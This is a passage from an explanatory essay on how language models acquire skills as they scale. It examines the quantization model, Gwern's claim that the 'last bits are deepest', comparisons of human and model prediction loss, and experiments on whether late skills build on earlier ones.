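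Newer training methods don't seem to have made rare facts much easier to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Among 93 models with published sizes, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size. When Li compared 100 models by date and adjusted for size, scores rose only about 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the link with size arose because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This doesn't obviously explain why scores at a given size barely rose over time.

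Two researchers have also found that newer models could answer questions about obscure facts that earlier models got wrong. Li, who works at Pine AI, used to ask new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. Michaud had a test question about his own paper on the quantization model, which language models failed until Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These anecdotes fit the idea that models learn rare facts last, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because the developers don't publish the sizes of these models and the later ones may also have trained on more text about the contest and the paper.

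### More than a count

Whether a model learns something depends on more than how often it appears in the training text. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of how well models handle rare words, compared models trained on 10 million words with models trained on 100 million. When the rarest words appeared equally often in both collections, the models trained on the smaller one handled them less well. The rest of the larger collection evidently helped, perhaps because a model that knows more about the surrounding language can learn more from each example.

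This matters for the theory because the quantization model assumes that a skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn. It may also help resolve the theory's mismatch with the Chinchilla exponents. The correction raised the exponent for text from 0.28 to 0.37, whereas the theory predicts about 0.26.

If models needed fewer examples of each skill as the amount of text grew, extra text would teach them more skills than the theory predicts, and the exponent for text would be higher. By the formula, the number of examples needed would have to fall by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in text to raise the exponent from 0.26 to 0.37. *LongTail-Swap* gives some reason to expect a fall, but it measured accuracy on rare words, not the number of examples needed, so it can't show whether the fall is large enough.

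Work on sparse autoencoders gives a different kind of support for learning by frequency. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break down a language model's internal activity into separate features, ideally one for each concept. Researchers at Anthropic found that larger sparse autoencoders had features for rarer chemical elements, as the quantization model would predict for a learner with limited room. But the larger learner here was the autoencoder, so the finding shows how frequency affects what this tool can detect in a language model. It doesn't show when the language model itself learned about each element.

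### Procedures

It is unclear whether procedures follow the same pattern as facts. Smith and colleagues say that their relation between size, frequency and recall hasn't been tested for procedural knowledge, and Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether theirs extends to other kinds of task. There is some earlier evidence that it might. Razeghi and others, cited by Kandpal and colleagues, found in 2022 that models' mathematical reasoning correlated with how often terms appeared in the training text. But the models may have been partly recalling familiar cases, which would make this evidence about facts rather than procedures.

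Li argues that facts and procedures scale differently. A model can't work out the year a contest began from general knowledge, so it has to store the date. A procedure applies to many cases, and better training can fit it into fewer parameters. Li cites the "Densing Law", other researchers' claim that models' capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. On this account, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests, while rare facts still require about as many parameters as before.

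If that is right, the size at which a model acquires a procedure depends heavily on how its developers train it. Small models may have had the capacity to learn skills that only large ones had in 2023. Rarity could still be the explanation, because developers may have made those skills more common in the training data by adding text that uses them. Li himself measured only facts, and his case about procedures relies on the other researchers' results.

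Another difficulty is that models do worse on some tasks as they grow, as Hu and colleagues note. In the quantization model, a larger network has every skill a smaller one has, so its loss should be no higher on the tokens that depend on those skills. Lower task scores could still be consistent with this, because they don't measure how well a model predicts text. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may predict that text better and score worse on a quiz.

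In January 2026, Michaud wrote that he favours a weaker hypothesis than the original one, and that he knows of no clean experiment that could refute the theory. Such an experiment is difficult with procedures. If a model learned an apparently common procedure late, one could say that the procedure was really several rarer quanta, and if the model learned it gradually, one could call it polygenic. With facts, researchers can estimate frequency before testing the model, and the results have generally supported the view that rare facts come last. To test procedures in a comparable way, researchers would need to identify a skill and count its uses before looking at when models learn it.

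## Does the last part of the prediction error hold the deepest reasoning?

Failures of reasoning cause some of the errors that language models still make, and a perfect predictor of text would have to reason well. But obscure names, writers' personal habits and slightly wrong probabilities for ordinary words also cause errors, probably a large share of them, and nobody has shown that reasoning accounts for most of what is left.

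In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued the opposite, that "the last bits are deepest". If he is right, models learn some skills late because those skills are hard, not because they are rare, as in the quantization model. The ever smaller gains from larger models could then matter far more than the size of those gains suggests.

### The argument

Gwern makes his case informally, but it comes to roughly five steps:

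1. Text depends on logic, causes, motives and history, even where the writer never mentions them.
2. A model in training learns the simplest and commonest patterns first, because they lower the loss fastest.
3. Once it has learned those, its remaining errors are mostly failures of understanding.
4. People predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, so a model that did as well would have to understand what they understand.
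5. The final reductions in loss therefore demand the most intelligence and are the most valuable.

He supports the conclusion with a comparison to human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and people differ mainly in how they handle unusual choices. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny average improvement can matter enormously if it affects the right decisions. The comparison shows how a small gain could be valuable, but not whether the small gains still open to a language model are of this kind.

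### From 8 bits to 0.7

Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss falls, counting in bits per character instead of per token:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Guess at random |
| About 5 | Use letters and spaces in the right proportions |
| 3–4 | Spell real words and punctuate, without making sense |
| Under 3 | Keep related words together, such as nautical terms |
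| About 2 | Write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1–2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict as well as a person |

The numbers are only illustrative, as Gwern points out. He drew on his experience with small networks that predicted one character at a time.

Once a model's loss is below 2 bits per character, real progress hardly changes the average. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that uses pronouns correctly will predict "she", while one that doesn't might give "he" an equal chance. The difference is 1 bit in a sentence of 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character, and Gwern estimates that perfect pronoun use would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping a whole story consistent would lower it by less than 0.0001, even though any reader would notice if the model described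 a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to use distant text late. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its loss at regular intervals. The loss soon came close to its final value when the model had little preceding text, but improved much more slowly when it had thousands of characters. The researchers describe the effect as small but significant.

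Scheibner and colleagues also tested three models that other groups had trained. On web pages, the predictions kept improving as the models saw more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. So text from several pages back helps, but using it need not involve reasoning. They suggest that a model could be gradually improving its estimate of something that stays constant throughout a document. The document's subject or style is an obvious candidate.

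### Naming the culprit

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel as an example in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). The novel is full of characters, events and clues, and on the last page the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal. Sutskever suggested that a model that can predict the next word, the criminal's name, must have understood the story.

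Suppose the novel is 500,000 characters long and has eight equally likely suspects. Identifying the culprit removes 3 bits of uncertainty, so it would lower the average loss over the book by 0.000006 bits per character. Someone who looked only at the average would never notice that the model had learned to solve the case.

The example supports the first step of Gwern's argument. If the clues settle the case and the model hasn't seen the book before, the best possible prediction requires working out who did it. But most models will improve their predictions somewhat without working this out. Their training data may include a review that gives away the ending, or they may have learned that crime writers rarely make the first person arrested the culprit. The example also doesn't show what fraction of a model's remaining errors are like this one.

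### What else is in the remaining error?

The argument depends most on its third step, the claim that once a model has learned the simple patterns, its remaining errors are mostly failures of understanding. Gwern's examples show that deep reasoning saves very few bits, but they don't show that the few bits still left to save mostly require deep reasoning.

An invented budget makes the gap in the argument easier to see. Under the corrected fit, Chinchilla had a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats per token, or roughly 0.06 bits per character if a token averages four characters. Take a model with slightly less than that, 0.05 bits per character, which comes to 50,000 bits over a million characters of text. They might divide up like this:

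| Source of avoidable error | Tokens affected | Bits saved on each | Total bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and other facts | 5,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Writers' habits and formatting | 30,000 | 0.5 | 15,000 | 30% |
| Ordinary wording, with probabilities slightly off | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Consistency over long passages | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 | 6% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 4% |

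In this table, reasoning saves the most bits per token but makes up only 4% of the total. A new model could halve the reducible loss by learning all the facts and a third of the habits, without reasoning any better. If it mastered all the reasoning instead, its loss could fall by just 0.002 bits per character. The real shares are unknown and could be very different, but Gwern's examples fit both this table and one in which reasoning has the largest share.

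There is a similar problem with Gwern's own numbers. He attributes the gap of more than 0.4 bits per character between models and people to everything models get wrong about causes, common sense and other people's intentions. Yet if keeping track of who is alive saves less than 0.0001 bits, it would take over 4,000 skills of that size to fill the gap. There may be that many, but rare facts and turns of phrase could fill it just as easily.

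Models don't seem to be running out of facts to learn, since even very large ones still do badly on obscure topics. If models always remove the easier errors first, they will eventually run out of facts and habits, and the shares will shift until only reasoning remains. But nobody knows whether they are using up unlearned facts any faster than unlearned reasoning.

A model with no reducible loss would have to reason perfectly, but it would also have to know every obscure fact that could in principle be learned from its training text, such as the names of third-division goalkeepers. We therefore can't use the requirements for a perfect model to work out what models learn last.

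### Rules, memorised answers and the middle of the range

Gwern has a good reason for expecting prediction to produce some real reasoning. He observes that a network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorising is easier when the training text contains only a few sums. But there are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and a memorised list grows with each new sum while the method stays the same size. Given enough varied examples, the method becomes the most compact way to predict the answers.

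This works only when a model sees many different cases of the same rule, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges. Gwern writes that a learner gets so much practice on very common problems that it can master each one separately, without noticing what they share. It may see too few cases of very rare problems to do better than memorise them. Flexible thinking is most useful for problems of middling frequency, which resemble one another but not too closely.

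That qualification is hard to reconcile with the claim that the last bits hold the deepest reasoning. If the final gains come from the rarest material, they should be mostly memorised cases, and the model should have learned the reasoning earlier, from somewhat more common problems. Both claims can hold only if the problems that look rarest are new combinations of familiar ones, so that a general method still applies to them.

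Gwern also lists reasons why the process might fail. There might not be enough text in existence to teach something as subtle as logical reasoning, the models might be far too small, or a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns indefinitely without ever learning to reason. He writes that the argument had always struck him as a kind of magic trick, impossible to refute but unconvincing. GPT-3 changed his mind, largely because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions.

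GPT-3 was good evidence that general abilities can come from predicting text at scale. But it acquired them while much of its reducible loss remained, so it doesn't show that the deepest abilities come last. Gwern gives more direct, though informal, evidence in a footnote. In his experience, the final small reductions in a model's loss substantially improve its writing. He adds that image classifiers can keep improving at new tasks after their scores on the original task level off. Better writing could reflect improved style or knowledge as well as better logic.

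### Are people a useful benchmark?

The argument uses the human error of 0.7 bits per character as the target for models. Gwern guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, and calculated that matching human error would take 2.2 million times as much compute. He called this extrapolation irresponsible and admitted that human results were available for very few of the usual tests.

Gwern's comparison of GPT-3 with people mixed up units, which made the gap between them look wider than it was. He gives GPT-3's loss as about 1.73, which comes from a formula in nats per token, but the human figure is in bits per character. GPT-3's loss converts to 2.5 bits per token, or about 0.6 bits per character if a token averages four characters. So GPT-3 may have been slightly ahead of people on this measure when Gwern wrote, although the comparison is rough because the people and the model were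 predicting different texts. The same mix-up led him to write that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, when the reduction in matching units was about a quarter.

The human figure is uncertain. It comes from a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which people tried to guess the next letter of a text. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and his results depend on how much text the players could see. Scheibner and colleagues found that language models scored within Shannon's limits when given 100 characters of context, but below half a bit per character when given thousands of characters on web pages. Two of these models had only about a billion parameters.

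*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) directly compared how well people and language models predicted the same passages in two experiments. The passages came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The two measures were how often the first guess was right and perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely options. On both, people did consistently worse than even GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

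These small models predicted better than people but plainly understood less, so predicting as well as a person doesn't require understanding as much as a person. This is a serious problem for the fourth step of the argument. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever disputed the claim that next-token prediction could never surpass human performance. Small models had already surpassed people at predicting the next token on average, without becoming better than people at much else.

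*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have won because they can store more general knowledge than people can, and adds that good predictors may still plan poorly. In the invented budget, a model that saves 20,000 bits by knowing more names can miss all 2,000 bits that depend on reasoning and still beat a person easily. So the experiment shows that a model can predict well without reasoning, but not that reasoning has no effect on prediction.

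The other reply is that Gwern's condition requires a model to predict every piece of text as well as a person does, while the small models beat people only on average. Such a model would have to match people on the detective's announcement as well as on copyright notices, and then it would be hard to deny that it understands a good deal. But this reply saves the argument by giving up average loss as the measure of progress, and the argument relied on the falling average to show that the deepest reasoning would come.

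### Hard to solve, easy to predict

Text that is difficult for people is not always hard for models to predict. People who train language models have noticed that good models often have a lower loss on challenging mathematics and code than on ordinary web text. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational can sensibly continue in only a few ways, whereas a blogger can mention a friend by name, change the subject or choose an odd word for no reason. Similarly, Scheibner and colleagues found that their models had significantly higher losses on poems than on Wikipedia articles or web pages, though few people would say that poems require more logical reasoning.

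Some of the blogger's choices contribute to the irreducible loss, but others follow from habits that a larger model could learn. Either way, the text on which a model's loss is highest doesn't necessarily require the most reasoning.

Gwern could answer that mathematics is predictable only to a model that has learned some mathematics, so a low loss there is a sign of understanding. That is partly right, but it would mean that the model had already learned the reasoning and that its remaining errors were mostly elsewhere. The model may also still fail at the interesting steps despite a low average loss. A page of proof contains hundreds of routine symbols and perhaps one step that takes real insight, and a model could predict the routine symbols almost perfectly while missing that step every time. In both cases, the size of the remaining loss doesn't measure how much reasoning is left to learn.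 Developers can also get models to learn mathematical skills earlier by training them on more mathematics, which suggests that the order of learning depends partly on the mix of text.

### Could the argument be wrong in a way that shows?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak and a strong claim about scale. The weak claim, that loss falls as a power law in training compute, is easy to test because the loss could stop falling, but it is not very interesting on its own. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong claim, since it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They add that researchers lack good tests for such abilities in machines, because nobody has a theory of how a machine's mind should develop that is comparable to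 what we know about how children and animals develop.

Gwern's essay is open to the criticism that no result could disprove its theory. He asks what larger models would learn and says that he doesn't know, and knows of nobody who does. If a theory predicts deep abilities at some unspecified lower loss, its supporters can respond to any model that lacks them by saying that its loss is still too high.

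But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin build unpredictability into the strong claim, and someone can think the last bits are deepest without accepting that part. The slogan implies a definite order, in which reasoning makes up a growing share of the remaining error as the loss falls. To test this, researchers could label a large sample of tokens in advance by whether a person would need a fact, a feel for style or several steps of inference to predict them, then compare models of increasing size. If Gwern is right, the inference tokens' share of the avoidable error should rise steadily. If facts never run out, it should stay roughly level or fall. Separating avoidable from unavoidable error for each kind of token would be the hard part, because nobody knows the irreducible loss. A much stronger model could stand in for the ideal predictor, but only if it was good at the reasoning in question.

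### Gwern's later view

Gwern has since become less confident that a falling average loss leads to human-like understanding. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, asks why even a model as small as GPT-2 seems to be superhuman at predicting text but does far worse than people at most other things. He concludes that something is missing from the simple story about pretraining, linking to his own earlier account of it. He suggests that people appear to be better at predicting the tokens that matter. He began the essay in April 2024, and the blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, describes it as recently completed.

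In the new essay, Gwern blames memorisation and argues that ordinary training takes a network to the nearest solution that works, a mixture of memorised text and statistical shortcuts. The shortcuts are real patterns, so they lower the loss on unseen text that resembles the training data, but they fail on problems that differ more from it. Once a network has found such a solution, further training does little to move it towards the underlying rule.

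Gwern takes hope from an effect called grokking. A small network that learns arithmetic may memorise all its training examples and fail on every new one. If training continues long enough, with constant pressure to keep the parameters small, the network sometimes switches to a general method and begins to get new examples right. Gwern proposes trying to produce this in a language model by nearly reversing current practice. Developers would train an enormous network, of perhaps 100 trillion parameters, on a small and very varied collection of around 100 million words. They would also repeatedly raise and lower the size of the training steps, to move the network away from solutions based on memory.

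For a first trial, he would train small models on arithmetic and judge them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, because ordinary problems would completely hide any progress on those in an overall average. He thinks a network that had mostly learned true arithmetic could even have a higher average loss than one that had memorised as much as possible.

Gwern still thinks that enough unusual cases could eventually force an ordinary model to find the right rules, but that this might take an impractically large amount of text. He labels his confidence in the new theory "unlikely". As evidence against the new theory, Goedecke cites BabyLM, a yearly competition to train good models on very little text, which has run for four years without producing a leap in generalisation. An experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model and limited data found no big jump either. Goedecke expects Gwern to reply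 that these models were much too small to memorise enough of their training text. A network of 100 trillion parameters would settle whether Gwern is right, but the largest openly released models have only a few trillion.

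## Are late skills built from earlier ones?

Experiments on small networks clearly show that some skills come late because a network has to learn other skills first. Language models with up to 13 billion parameters also tend to manage simple tasks before they can combine them, but this could have other explanations. Nobody has shown that missing prerequisites delay the skills found only in the largest models.

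The quantization model treats skills as independent, so it leaves out the possibility that a skill comes late because it depends on earlier ones. For example, if long division requires subtraction, it could come late without being rare, and it might be easy to learn once the network can subtract.

### Parity tasks with shared parts

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied when a network can be trained on one narrow skill alone. Their artificial task extends sparse parity, the odd-or-even task from the early tests of the quantization model, so that some subtasks build on others. Networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of subtasks to learn a narrow one. The simpler subtasks provided a curriculum that made learning substantially faster.

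Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, tested a similar case with three tasks on strings of 32 bits. The first task was to decide whether bits 1 and 2 contained an odd number of ones, the second was to do the same for bits 3 and 4, and the third was to do it for all four bits. There are 35,960 possible sets of four bits that a network might have to search through for the third task, compared with 496 possible pairs for each of the others. But a network that has solved both two-bit tasks can skip this search, because the four bits contain an odd number of ones exactly when one pair does and the other doesn't.

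The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it mastered both pairs. This order is only weak evidence that the pairs helped, because four-bit parity is harder and would probably have come later anyway. So the researchers replaced the task with the parity of four other bits, which was equally common and equally hard but which the two pairs didn't help with. The network took much longer to learn this task. It did eventually make progress, so in this experiment the prerequisites saved time but weren't necessary.

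### Falling dominoes

Liu, Liu and colleagues use the term "domino effect" for cases where one skill starts to improve rapidly just as another is complete. This also happens between unrelated skills. When they trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other, the network began to improve rapidly on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

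This happens because of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss, so a skill that is ten times rarer gets a signal ten times weaker. Sign gradient descent moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the signal only to choose the direction. At first, the common skill determines almost every direction. Once the network has learned that skill, its signal fades, and the rare skill determines the directions of steps that are as large as before. Adam, a widely used optimizer, behaves somewhere between the two.

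The domino model is an idealised version of this process. The network learns skills strictly one at a time, and each takes the same time, so the time needed to reach the n-th skill is proportional to n. After S training steps the network has learned a number of skills proportional to S, and the reducible loss shrinks as S^−α. The quantization model instead makes the learning time proportional to 1/p_n, which grows as n^(α+1). With α = 0.34, the predictions compare as follows:

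| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the n-th skill | proportional to n^1.34 | proportional to n |
| Time for the 1,000th skill compared with the 100th | 22 times as long | 10 times as long |
| Exponent for training steps | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If a model sees each token once, training steps and text grow together, so the domino model's equal exponents can be compared with the corrected Chinchilla fit, which has 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for text. They are closer to that fit than the quantization model's exponents are, so the quantization model's error in the exponent for text may come partly from its assumption about learning time. But the evidence for the domino model is not strong. When Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 parity subtasks, the best settings of Adam tended to give exponents between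 the two models' predictions. They also don't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

In the domino model, frequency alone determines the order in which skills are learned, and no skill depends on another. So we can't infer that a later skill builds on an earlier one just because it starts when the earlier one is complete.

To include real dependence, the researchers used a more detailed description, the resource model:

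du_i/dt = −η × B_i × p_i × u_i / (p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + … + N_0)

Here u_i is the part of skill i that the network hasn't yet learned, p_i is the skill's frequency, η sets the overall speed, and N_0 represents wasted effort. The skills share a budget, most of which goes to common skills the network hasn't learned. The gate B_i is meant to stay small until the network has learned the prerequisites for skill i.

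In one simulated chain of three skills, each skill needed the one before it, so the rarest was learned first and the most common last. But in a larger simulation, where either of two prerequisites was enough, the skill at the end of the chain was not the last one learned. A skill with many layers of prerequisites doesn't have to be learned late if there is a quick route to it.

### When a combination comes before its parts

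Prerequisites and frequency can also pull in opposite directions. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose a rule for this:

time to learn a skill ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand is how often the skill helps, much like use frequency. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network already knows. For example, computing x^8 is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times. On this view, a skill's difficulty can fall sharply during training.

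One test of the rule used hierarchical sparse parity. In the simplest form, the parent task is to find the parity of a few bits. The child task combines that answer with the parity of some other bits, and its answer is 0 only if both parities are 1. The network is given the bits, a task label and the correct final answer, but not the fact that the child task contains the parent task.

Networks learned the parent task first when the child task was 1.1 times as common, but learned most of the children first when the child was five times as common. The functions were the same in both cases, so the order depended on the mix of training examples as well as on how the tasks were related. The researchers interpret the child-first order as a shortcut, in which the network learns the combination without building on the parent.

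In another of their experiments, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. On one task, the network's loss paused at half a bit after it had learned the task's own parity, then fell again when it learned the shared one. Half a bit is exactly the loss expected from knowing only the task's own parity. When that parity is 0, the answer must be 1. When it is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Some of the gradual declines in loss on single tokens in Pythia could also be series of steps, but with too many steps to see separately.

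Minniti and colleagues also suggest that some skills may be rare because they are combinations of other skills. Common routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, can combine into many specialised ones, such as finding a particular kind of bug in a program. If, for illustration, each level had ten times as many skills as the level below, and each skill were useful a twentieth as often, the frequency of the k-th most used skill would fall roughly as k^−1.3. This is the kind of power law simply assumed in the quantization model. Ranking skills by their rarity in ordinary text would then give much the same order as ranking them by depth.

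No one has measured whether natural language has this structure, and Minniti and colleagues say they haven't tested their framework on natural language or large language models. Their closest experiment used a small network that turns numerals into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They tried to reconstruct its skills from saved versions of the network, and the skills that appeared later tended to be less frequent and to involve changes to more of the network.

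### The order of skills in language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in real language models. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before combinations of them, even though nobody arranges the training text that way.

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", translate "hello" into French or name a country's capital. The composites chain such operations, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and reversing the letters to give "olleh". They ran the tasks on about 20 saved versions of each model from the first trillion tokens of its training, or the first 300 billion for Pythia. They recorded a task as emerging when the model's accuracy on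 it first passed a fixed threshold.

The models came from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The paper describes nine models, which make 36 pairs, but it reports results for 45 pairs because its main results table includes a tenth model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, which is missing from the description. The appendix leaves this model out and has 36 pairs.

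At a threshold of 80% accuracy, the orders in which two models learned the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying text and working out simple pronouns came early. Changing upper case to lower case and back came next, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The hardest and most heavily combined tasks came last, if they came at all.

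Composite skills emerged no earlier than any of their parts in 54 of 76 cases (71%). In 19 cases the composite came before one part, and in 3 it came before both. The 71% is well above the one third expected if a composite and its two parts appeared in random order without ties. But it includes ties, which are likely because each model has only about 20 saved versions.

All three cases in which a composite skill appeared before both of its parts involved finding a first letter. This may be a quirk of the test, since the simple version of that task used whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words.

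The researchers could also predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change during training without testing it on that task along the way. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer. Tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves, so they predicted each composite's curve from those of its neighbours. Across nine models and 26 composites, the average R² ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84.

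This R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high even when the predicted curve has the right shape but sits too high or too low. Predictions from simple tasks alone kept a fairly high R², between 0.49 and 0.86, but their average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. The simple tasks therefore gave a fair idea of when a model would improve on a composite, but a poor idea of its score.

### Why combined tasks might come later

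A composite task could emerge later than its parts, even if it required no new skill, because the model has to get both parts right. The 71% figure therefore doesn't show that learning the parts helps a model learn the composite. Suppose a model turns verbs into their "-ing" form correctly 80% of the time, capitalises correctly 80% of the time and makes the two kinds of error independently. It has just reached the 80% threshold on both simple tasks, but it will get only 64% of the composites right. It needs about 89% on each part to reach 80% on the composite.

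Rarity is another possible cause. Plurals in capital letters are less common in text than plurals, and French words spelled backwards hardly occur. Liu, Sun and colleagues didn't compare the order of emergence with how often each skill appears in the training text. But LLM360's two models were trained on very different mixtures, one with much more code, and their orders still had a correlation of 0.87. If frequency alone explained the order, it might have differed more between the two models, although basic operations like making plurals may be common in both mixtures.

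The agreement between models also depends on the definition of emergence. The researchers tried a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a set fraction of its own best score on a task. The average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. They argue that this measure is misleading, because a weak model can pass a relative threshold early without being any good at the task. That objection is fair, but the drop also suggests that much of the agreement under fixed thresholds reflects which tasks are hard, since every model reaches 80% on a difficult task late or never.

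Liu, Sun and colleagues mention a more direct definition of dependence, used in a 2023 project called Skill-It. By this definition, skill B depends on skill A if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. The parity experiment tested for this by swapping bits, but observing the order in which skills appear doesn't test for it.

### Do combinations improve along with their parts?

Models might also become competent at combinations of several skills at very similar scales to the skills themselves. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue for this in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They start from the scaling law and use statistics to work out what a falling loss implies about skills, without analysing the training process.

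A simplified calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the texts that need a typical skill. If errors on different skills don't make each other more likely, it should fail on no more than about 20% of the texts that need two skills. If the failure rate for single skills halves to 5%, the model fails on at most about 10% of the pairs, so it handles pairs as well as it used to handle single skills. If failures fell in proportion to reducible loss, halving them would take about 50 times as much compute under the corrected Chinchilla fit. Matching the earlier single-skill performance would therefore take less than 100 times as much compute for pairs of skills, and less than 1,000 times as much for groups of three.

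This is surprising because there are so many combinations. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs, but over 8 trillion groups of five. No training set could include good examples of all of them, so a model would have to handle many combinations it was never trained on. Arora and Goyal call this slingshot generalization, because it appears to go beyond what the usual theory of learning allows.

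Their result depends on assumptions about how texts draw on skills, and my simplified calculation assumes that combining skills is no harder than getting each one right.

 

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its theory, a model learns a skill only after it has learned every prerequisite on the level below, and more advanced skills have to appear together more often in the training text before the model can combine them. Both theories assume an answer to whether combining skills is hard in itself, so neither can settle that question.

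Tests of whether models can combine skills have had mixed results. Skill-Mix, which Liu, Sun and colleagues discuss, tests whether models can combine several language skills in new ways. It tests finished models, so it can't show when they learned to do this. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 openly released models examples of two simple operations, each marked by a symbol, and some examples of both together. In one case, the operations were replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order.

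The models got better at combining two operations when given more examples of the combination, but usually got worse when given more examples of the separate operations. Average accuracy for Llama with 13 billion parameters fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed just one of the two operations. They already knew about opposites, so the missing ability was recognising that the task had two steps. The result shows that a model can have both parts of a skill and still fail at the whole. Current models might not fail in the same way, since many of those tested date from 2023 and the task used unfamiliar symbols explained only in the prompt.

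### Logic before language

If early skills speed up later ones, teaching a model something useful before ordinary pretraining should help. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tried this with formal logic in *Logic Before Language*. They generated derivations from 247 rules, such as inferring Q from "P implies Q" and P, and trained a network to predict the next step. After about 2.5 billion tokens, they replaced the parts of the network that handle vocabulary, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The finished model had 254 million parameters.

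The models were tested on 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum study, including verb forms, reading comprehension and some composites. The model trained first on logic reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model trained from scratch. By the end of training, it scored 87.4% and the model trained from scratch scored 77.3%. The kind of early training mattered, since starting with nested brackets gave 80.3% and starting with procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%.

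Little of this showed up in the average loss. Training on logic first lowered the final loss by only about 0.01 nats, and the model that started with brackets reached the same loss but scored seven points lower on the tasks.

The experiment tests cause and effect more directly than a study of the order of emergence does, but its main results come from one training run for each method. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one model with early symbolic training reached 80%, which may favour those models. The model without logic still learned most of the same skills, so logic helped but was not a prerequisite. Cheng and colleagues found that early logic training left the network with a more compact internal organisation, so it may have given the network a better starting point for learning in general, rather than skills that later ones were built from.

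### The skills of the largest models

The strongest evidence that late skills are built from earlier ones comes from the smallest networks. In the parity experiments, when researchers removed the connection between a skill and its parts, the networks learned the skill later. Nobody has done the equivalent with a large language model. Researchers would have to train two models on nearly the same text, removing the passages that teach one part of a skill from one model's text but keeping the examples of the full skill in both. If the model without those passages learned the full skill much later, the skill would probably depend on that part.

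The implicit curriculum study can't fill this gap, because Liu, Sun and colleagues deliberately chose tasks simple enough for models with about a billion parameters to learn eventually. Most of these tasks combine at most two or three operations, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would learn them early. The order in which small models learn to make plurals and then capitalise them is weak evidence about why only a much larger model can, say, find a subtle error in a long proof.

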